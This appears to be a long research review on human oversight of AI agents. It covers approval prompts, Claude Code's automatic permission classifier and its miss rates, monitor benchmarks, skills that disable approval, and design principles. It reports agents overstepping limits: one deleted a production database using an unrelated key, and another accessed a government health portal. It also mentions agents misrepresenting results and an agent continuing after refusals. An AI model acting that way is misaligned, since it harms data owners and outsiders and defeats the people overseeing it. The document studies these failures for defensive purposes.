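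*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work whose success no single number could measure. The researchers gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

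They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their own computing environment. But they gave up promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that their evidence couldn't support. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from the model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

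AI critics had made many of the same objections. Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a conference referee, and in about fifteen rounds the referee never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the data-detection paper, it objected that six failed signals didn't prove the general claim. The agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The critics also listed the decisive faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the critics could tell good research from bad or would have rejected every paper.

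Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's experiment, these agents did not hide or misrepresent their results. They often dropped attractive claims when a test contradicted them. The difference could come from the models or the tasks, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score. In either case, reading the write-up was not enough to judge the research's value.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since. The more lasting difficulty is that the reviewers needed days to grade the answers, even though they had spent months on the same questions. Freivalds' test takes a checker only a fraction of the worker's effort, but here the best available checkers were people who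 had done the work themselves.

Ordinary peer review is a weak substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process.

Outsiders also often lack the records they would need to check the work. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or activity records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% came with an account of how anyone had checked that the results were new.

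### Showing users the choices an agent did not report

A user who can't judge a whole research project may still be able to judge one decision in it, if someone points it out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, language models that read an agent's work and pick out decisions the user should verify. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records from a dataset, which changes which people the conclusions describe. The user may have a clear view on whether that is acceptable but never learn that it happened.

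Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts, each with 100 software tasks or sessions. In one part, the researchers deleted requirements from the instructions, and the monitor must identify which of the finished program's behaviours the instructions no longer specify. In another, they changed the program so that it departed from its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The last part uses records of real people working with coding agents. The monitor receives the record up to the point where the user objected, and must identify the decision that prompted the objection.

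Sun and colleagues also propose organising the evidence before the monitor reads it. For an activity record, the method groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported, and links each item to its place in the original record. It builds this structure with fixed rules instead of a language model, so this step can't add invented evidence.

On the real sessions, the method helped all eight tested models find evidence. The monitors found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions without the method, depending on the model, and in 37% to 61% with it. Finding evidence was easier than understanding the decision. With the organised evidence, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the monitor's account matched the decision the user had objected to.

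Long records made the task harder. For three of the models, the monitor without the method found the right evidence in an average of 67% of sessions with the shortest third of the records, but 42% with the longest third. Users need the most help with long records, because they are least likely to read those themselves.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, an agent's new method scored higher than the old one, but the records showed that it had received a larger search budget. In another, the instructions called for both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds) without specifying which mattered more. Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. Without the added review, Codex did not mention the key problem in any of the five tasks.

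Five selected cases can't show how often such a review would help. The benchmark tests the monitors and not the people who would use them, so it doesn't show whether users make better decisions after seeing the evidence, or whether they start to skip the warnings as they skip approval prompts. A monitor that misses half of the important decisions could also make users too confident about the ones it doesn't flag. But users don't need to be able to write or check the code to choose between accuracy and recall, so they can make that choice better than the agent.

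## Records of agents in use

In an experiment, researchers decide what a person reviews, but in ordinary use people choose how closely to watch an agent, and many turn approval prompts off. The most detailed records of these choices come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own product. Most of the work in those sessions is programming, and programmers can often run the result to see whether it works. The records therefore describe people who can check more of an agent's work than most users can.

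### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This protects them only while they are paying attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily follow it. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25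 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people are likely to watch an agent for that long.

Users interrupt agents for many reasons, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often they detect errors. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

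The rise with experience also has several possible causes. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February used the agent about five times a day. Such people may have differed from casual users from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting for it.

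Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It often stopped for something only the user could supply, such as a choice between approaches (35% of stops), the meaning of a vague request (13%), or a missing password or other access (12%). It asked for approval or confirmation of an action in only 11% of stops. In theory, questions about the user's wishes are the most useful kind, but Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

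Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so people supervised less where more could go wrong. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

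Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be higher. If these actions occurred at random at this rate, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

### Single actions and whole plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

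The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that users push back when a proposal gives them something to judge. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so a user who could not explain what a command does can still see that the agent is about to build the wrong thing. Refusing a plan also leads to a better plan, while refusing a command may only delay the work.

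Users who reject a plan have not necessarily found a fault in it. Many may only have wanted to add a detail, and Anthropic did not compare the quality of accepted and rejected plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted flawed plans no more often than correct ones.

Many users avoided permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. About 62% of users had used that mode or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Nearly half had written standing rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

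### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the system that now replaces most prompts. An action passes through these steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
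3. A separate language model examines everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. Its first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
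6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the checking model to approve something dangerous.

The check mainly concerns permission. A user who asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program) has not authorised it to delete the copies on a shared server. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

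The automatic check can replace an approval prompt as protection against damage, but users still need another way to find out whether the result is right. An agent that misreads a tax rule and enters the wrong deduction has not destroyed anything or exceeded its instructions, so the check would let the mistake through.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but counted something the user said as permission for it.

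Users get control back after 20 blocked actions, or three in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely rare unless the mistakes came in clusters. A session that returns to manual approval has therefore probably run into a real problem. But if the check wrongly allows a dangerous action, the user never gets a chance to stop it.

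The programmer Simon Willison thinks the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses some dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred in real sessions with and without the automatic check. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant harm about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

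Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved harm of at least that severity from an action the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill, in the tasks they took on and in how much damage their agents could do. A company that adopts the automatic check may also keep better backups and restrict its agents more tightly, which would make the check look more effective than it is. The check could instead look less effective than it is if people choose it for long, ambitious jobs in which more can go wrong.

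Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer than the other when both are equally safe. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, 10 of each contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 20. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones in total, harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in automatic mode if, for example, blocked attempts made a flag more likely. Anthropic's report gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the number of sessions they came from.

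Some harmful actions in "manual" sessions may also have gone ahead without anyone seeing a request, since nearly half of users had standing rules that skip some prompts. The figures fit the results of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, but they are much weaker evidence that the check prevents harm. Randomly assigning new users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would give a fairer comparison.

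### Instructions that change oversight

Oversight also depends on instructions written by other people, because many agents load skills, which are reusable instruction files for particular kinds of task. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English skills from public code repositories. About 5.8%, or roughly 88,000, contained at least one line that loosened oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. More skills, 16.9%, contained at least one line that tightened it, such as an instruction to wait for approval before releasing software.

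In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the lines that loosened oversight applied unconditionally, rather than only to test systems or to cases the user had authorised. About 12,500 skills had both a line that loosened oversight and a risky capability, such as running destructive commands or acting with administrator rights. Among the families of similar skills that loosened oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies.

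The 5.8% is probably slightly low, because the program that classified the skills missed more loosening lines than it wrongly reported. These are counts of files, some of which may never have been used. Still, the files show how a user who installs a skill somebody else wrote could lose approval prompts without deciding to.

### What people say they will delegate

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Because they were describing their own behavior, they probably overstated how careful they were.

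The respondents distinguished clearly between kinds of action:

| Kind of access or action | Response |
|---|---|
| Reading without changing anything | 98.1% were more willing to allow it |
| Working in an isolated environment | 82.2% were more willing to allow it |
| Deleting files | 69.2% were less willing, and 23.4% would never allow it |
| Using sensitive data | 61.7% would never allow it |
| Acting with administrator rights | 56.1% would never allow it |

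These preferences are tied mostly to how much damage an action could do and whether someone could undo it, like the students' wish to approve an email before an agent sent it. They are tied less closely to how easily a person could judge the result. An agent that only reads files can still draw a false conclusion, and the person who gave it access may not notice.

Practitioners also combined several kinds of oversight. About 69% interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. Two in five sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. Time pressure could keep people from checking as carefully as they intended. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some code, generating it without reading it, and releasing it once it passed a test.

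One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while using it to fix a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A similar problem can arise when Claude Code's check blocks an agent and tells it to look for another route, because the user may object to the whole approach, not just one command.

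The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages do not represent programmers in general. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers on balance favoured automation by an agent for 46.1% of the tasks, especially repetitive ones. But in 45% of the occupations, workers most often preferred a roughly equal partnership with the agent. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

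The workers rated tasks from their own jobs, which they could probably check better than almost anyone else. It makes sense for them to want to stay involved in those tasks if their judgment improves the result. The survey does not show whether they would also want to stay involved in a task outside their field, such as a tax return, where they could contribute less.

### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second database deletion mentioned earlier happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the system when it hit a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage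 volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data.

The agent did not propose the deletion first, although it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. An approval prompt might have prevented the loss, since nobody at PocketOS would knowingly have agreed to delete the live database. But a prompt showing only the raw command could have looked harmless, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The agent's description could have looked harmless too, because the agent had assumed the volume belonged to the test system. Crane would have needed a prompt stating that the volume held live customer data to make a useful decision.

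In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used a programming interface, where the same deletion took effect at once and could not be cancelled. The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and his customers rebuilt their recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

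Railway later recovered the missing data, and Crane confirmed this, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He could not have counted on the recovery, because when another customer lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

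The same deletion was therefore reversible through only one of the two routes, until the hosting company later made it reversible through both. A rule that an agent must ask before doing anything irreversible works only if the agent, or the system that enforces the rule, has this kind of information.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular operations, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the website did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the agent had far more access than its task required. The case also casts some doubt on practitioners' confidence in agents that only read, because the agent could delete the data only after reading a file that contained the key.

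### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached the records of individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

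An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in June, and published accounts mention no request for approval. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, could hardly have checked an action by an agent it did not know about. OpenAI had records of what the agent did but found the breach only in mid-August, while reviewing past training and testing. The agent had reached four government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public inbox.

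Reviewing the finished research would probably not have exposed the breach, because a correct statistic looks the same however an agent obtained it. Someone had to examine the agent's actions. The flowcharts that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, because the process looked reasonable but the answer was wrong. A reviewer who sees only the answer or only the process can miss a serious failure in the other.

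The agency could repair the weakness in its system, and OpenAI could delete any copies of the files, but neither could undo the disclosure. The long delay also kept the agency from starting its own investigation and repairs sooner. An approval prompt gives no say to outsiders who may be harmed. Even if the agent had asked its user for permission, the user would have been deciding about someone else's files.

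### The Air Canada chatbot

A chatbot's advice can cause a loss even if the chatbot takes no action. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not grant the reduction after the customer had travelled. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

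In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The chatbot acted for the airline, not the customer, and was much simpler than the agents at PocketOS and OpenAI. But it behaved like a suggest-only agent. Keeping the final decision did not help Moffatt, who based it on the chatbot's false statement.

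Moffatt could have checked that statement in a few minutes, because the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. People may skip even a quick check if nothing suggests they need it. The airline could also have easily reversed the loss by refunding the difference at any time, but it declined, and the dispute lasted more than a year.

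### What incident records leave out

These three cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Each became known because someone noticed a loss and publicised it, and there is no count of similar tasks that went well. Larger collections have the same limitation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. In 453 of them, the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, and in the other 242 the agent was taking the lead. People may use closely supervised systems far more, so these figures don't show that such systems fail more often. According to the paper, its counts describe what people have reported, not how common each kind of failure is.

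The collection is incomplete even as a count of reported cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents.

Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to enter public records. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The charge to his card made the mistake obvious. PocketOS's customers noticed the missing bookings as soon as people arrived to collect their cars. But if an agent claims the wrong tax deduction or recommends an unnecessary repair, the user may never find out and so never report it. The failures that users are least able to check are therefore the most likely to be missing from the databases, and their absence doesn't show that they are rare.

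Anthropic can count sessions, approvals and interruptions in its usage data, but it rarely knows whether the finished work was right. To estimate how often agents fail at work their users cannot judge, experts would have to check a random sample of finished jobs, including those nobody complained about.

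## Design principles for human oversight

How people should oversee a service agent depends on who can judge its work and when. An approval prompt prevents a mistake only if the user can recognise it in time. Otherwise, users need another protection, such as a cancellation period, an outside expert, a limit on the agent's powers or a supplier that pays for the agent's errors.

### If the user can check beforehand

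A user who can judge proposals should approve a few important decisions and leave the other steps to the agent. When an agent books a holiday, the user might approve the itinerary at the start and the payment at the end, but not the forty searches and form entries in between. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends placing checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and before actions that affect people other than the user. It points out that a checkpoint after the payment records consent too late.

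Tomašev and colleagues would also let routine steps run without interruption. When uncertainty rises or something unexpected happens, the system would make approval more demanding, for example by requiring the user to give a reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows the user all the changes together. The user could then notice harmful combinations, such as a file of raw invoice rows followed by an email that sends the file out. Batch review works only if the agent can hold back the changes until the user has seen them, or undo them afterward.

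A prompt is worth showing only if it prevents more loss on average than the interruption causes. If an interruption causes a loss of 1, a routine step with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 5 does not justify a prompt, because even a perfect reviewer would prevent a loss of only 0.05 on average.

Showing users fewer prompts saves time, but the evidence that it improves their judgment is mixed. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they engage with plans. But participants in He and colleagues' experiment distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones, and people in Yan's experiment were no more careful when they saw about half as many prompts. Designers who remove prompts should therefore also improve the ones that remain, for instance by stating what will happen if the user agrees.

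### If the user can check only afterwards

Some faults, such as a noisy hotel room or a payment to the wrong supplier, appear only after the agent has acted. Designers can prepare for these by making actions reversible, delaying their effects and keeping records.

The value of a delay can be calculated in the same way as the value of a prompt. If 10% of an agent's orders are wrong, each wrong order loses 40, and someone catches half of them before the delay ends, the delay saves an average of 2 per order and is worthwhile if waiting costs less than that. Unlike a prompt, a delay allows time for new evidence, such as a confirmation email or a question from a colleague. It does not help with errors that nobody notices before it ends, and it can defeat the purpose of an urgent task, such as buying the last seat on a train.

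Tomašev and colleagues propose combining a delay with a deposit. The agent's side puts down a deposit before starting, and the result counts as accepted unless the user challenges it within a set period. The user must put down a matching deposit to challenge it, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that an automatic procedure cannot.

Letting users challenge work before a panel gives suppliers a reason to do it well, but it protects users best when they can judge the result. Suppose a successful challenge recovers a payment of 100 and a failed one forfeits a bond of 100. A challenge is worthwhile only if the user has more than a 50% chance of winning. A car owner who thinks there is a 30% chance that a repair was unnecessary would lose money on average by challenging it. Reducing the bond to 25 lowers the threshold to 20%, but the panel would probably hear more unfounded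 complaints.

Records are the most common of these protections, at least in public documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. They found clear evidence of activity records in 37 of the 63. Only 6 made it clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent, 4 described an independent check, 2 described a way to recover from errors, and 1 described a way for affected people to challenge an action.

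They chose documents for their technical detail, so the counts do not describe the whole field, and companies may have controls they do not publish. The imbalance still fits their warning that, even with good records, users may be left to find errors too late to prevent them. They recommend tracing a single action from the permission that allowed it to the means of correcting it. If an agent cancels another passenger's booking, for example, that passenger needs to know which organisation is responsible and how to get the booking back, and even a perfect log on the agent's computer does not provide this.

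### If only an expert or a sample can reveal errors

A user who lacks the expertise to check a result can pay someone else to do it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a certified human expert, a specialised auditing agent or a panel. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work. A tax adviser who receives a fee from the agent's supplier for each approved return would not meet this requirement.

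An expert who checks only a sample of decisions can estimate the error rate and also deter a supplier from cheating. Suppose a supplier earns an extra 30 whenever its agent recommends an unnecessarily expensive warranty. If the expert checks one recommendation in 50 and recognises 80% of the bad ones, the checks catch 1.6% of all bad recommendations. Cheating remains profitable unless the penalty exceeds 30/0.016, or 1,875, so making the supplier return the 30 would not be enough to deter it. Penalties do not deter honest mistakes in this way, but an audit can still show the supplier what to fix.

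AI reviewers would cost less than human ones. Tomašev and colleagues describe a method that has several agents judge a result and rewards those that agree with the majority. If three reviewers each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The reward also encourages each reviewer to predict the others' answers instead of finding the right one.

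Because reliable checks are expensive, Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They want a minimum level of reliability for every user, and compulsory checks for some tasks, such as making financial transactions and handling health data.

### If nobody can check the whole result

People may be able to judge the parts of a result even if nobody can judge the whole. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a user delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

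An agent asked whether a car needs new brake pads could split the question into the thickness of the old pads, the manufacturer's minimum thickness and the price of a new set. The owner can check these against a photograph of the gauge, the manual and a price list without a mechanic's training.

Splitting has drawbacks, and Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable tasks with low stakes. Small errors add up: if a task has 20 parts and each is 99% likely to be right after checking, the chance that all of them are right is only 82%, assuming the errors are independent. Correct parts can also form a wrong answer. For example, the brake pads may be worn, but the noise that worried the driver may come from a wheel bearing. Splitting doesn't help people check some claims because nobody can find the part that is false, as in the prime-number example from research on debate. The method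 is a proposal, and it is not known how many everyday tasks it would suit.

Where people still cannot check parts of a task, designers can limit what the agent can do, which security engineers call least privilege. Tomašev and colleagues would grant sensitive access only for one task and restrict it to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent would pass on only the access that part needs. At PocketOS, a key that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

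*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two sets of controls can look equally capable but differ in how much damage they allow and how easily people can inspect or undo it. For example, an agent that clicks through a bank's website could reach the loan page by mistake, whereas an agent with a single function for paying approved suppliers could not.

Limits of this kind work without anyone judging the result, like the ceiling on insurance cover in the theory of delegation. They cap the damage but don't improve the work, and they make the agent less useful. A cap on each action is not enough, since an agent limited to €50 per purchase can still waste €5,000 in a hundred purchases.

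Users can also benefit from knowing the agent's objective. In Erlei's experimental markets, buyers who could see the objective of the seller's AI avoided most of the selfish models without having to judge any treatments. Real suppliers would have to disclose commissions and instructions, and an independent party would have to verify the disclosures. Even accurate disclosures do not protect users against honest mistakes.

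Liability protected buyers most in those experiments, as long as the fault was discovered. Liability is harder to assign when one agent hires another. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the user for new authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice the company behind the agent would pay. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for an arrangement in which a person with little control takes the blame. An approval prompt can create one if the supplier treats a click as consent to a risk that the user could not assess.

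If a plausible mistake would be ruinous and none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the user should not delegate to the agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring can make an agent more expensive than a person for high-stakes work. A human professional may be just as hard to check, but often has a licence that can be revoked and insurance that pays for errors.

### Whether a good record earns more freedom

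Many designers favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with narrow powers and gains wider ones as it proves reliable. In Tomašev and colleagues' version, an agent with little reputation faces close oversight and a limit on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. This approach makes sense when the new work resembles the old, but it is much less convincing when an agent that proved reliable on tasks people can check is given more freedom on tasks they can't.

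Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and fails 1% of the 900 that users can check and 30% of the 100 that they cannot. Users notice the 9 failures in the first group and none of the 30 in the second. The recorded success rate is 99.1%, but the true rate is 96.1%. On the jobs that users cannot check, where they most need to know the success rate, it is 70%. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could also improve its record deliberately by accepting only easy jobs.

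In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a stricter rule called justified delegation. An agent should gain new powers only where there is evidence that people can trace its actions, keep its authority within bounds, detect failures, recover from them safely and exercise suitable control. They present this as a rule of thumb, not a tested law. By this standard, a narrow coding agent whose work goes through automated tests and version control may deserve more freedom than a more capable agent that clicks through someone's online account. A good record shows that an agent is competent at the tasks it has done, but doesn't help people detect failures on other tasks.

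An agent's record on tasks that people can check may partly carry over to tasks they cannot. An agent that has stayed within its permissions in thousands of jobs will probably do so in the next one, and reviewers can find violations in a log even if nobody can judge the result. Correctness is less likely to carry over, because developers can train a model to be right only where they can tell whether it is. On other tasks, training on human approval may teach the model to be persuasive instead. A fairer test would include some tasks that users cannot check but experts have already solved at great expense, and would base the agent's freedom on its results on those tasks. The test would need many of them, because an agent that is right only 70% of the time has a 34% chance of getting three in a row right.

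### How overseeing can wear down skill

Giving an agent more freedom is safe only if people can still notice when they should withdraw it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will keep this ability, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise an agent get out of practice and lose track of the work, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. Supervisors then turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

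Tired reviewers may also change how the agent behaves. If developers use approvals as a sign of success in training, these reviewers will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and later versions will produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed.

A loss of skill among reviewers can cancel out improvements in the agents. If an agent errs 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 4% of the final results are wrong. If a better agent errs 5% of the time but the reviewer now catches only 20% of the errors, 4% of the final results are still wrong.

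The evidence for the decline includes studies of lost skill in people who use AI, early measurements of brain activity during essay writing with language models, and developers' accounts of becoming less familiar with their code. A more direct test would be to plant errors in agents' work over several months and measure how many their supervisors catch at the start and at the end.

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. The main ones are:

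| Remedy | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Slow, and no help to someone with no basis for a view |
| Probing questions | The system asks the reviewer, for example, what evidence would change their mind | Can become another routine click |
| Automatic pre-checks | Software tests whatever needs no judgment | Misses errors of judgment |
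| Planted errors | Managers insert known mistakes, and a reviewer who misses them takes a break or retrains | A form of workplace surveillance |
| Tracking review times | Managers look for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same | Reviewers may learn to wait before clicking |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Nobody reviews for too long | Needs more staff |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers regularly do the task themselves | Gives up some of the time saved |
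| Separate roles and rewards | Reviewers gain nothing from approving and have no output targets | Reduces output |

Most of these remedies depend on having an employer. A household, for example, cannot rotate its reviewers. Practice preserves only skills people already have, so it could help an accountant who reviews an agent's tax returns, but not a car owner who never knew how to diagnose an engine. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

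They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display eliminates fatigue. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot produce that progress if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to correct ones.

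### The case for automatic checks

Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, so the disagreement is over how much people should still do themselves. Unlike people, software does not get tired or lose skills through lack of practice. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. On that evidence, people add little to the review of individual commands. But software cannot determine what a user wants unless the user states it, either in advance or when prompted.

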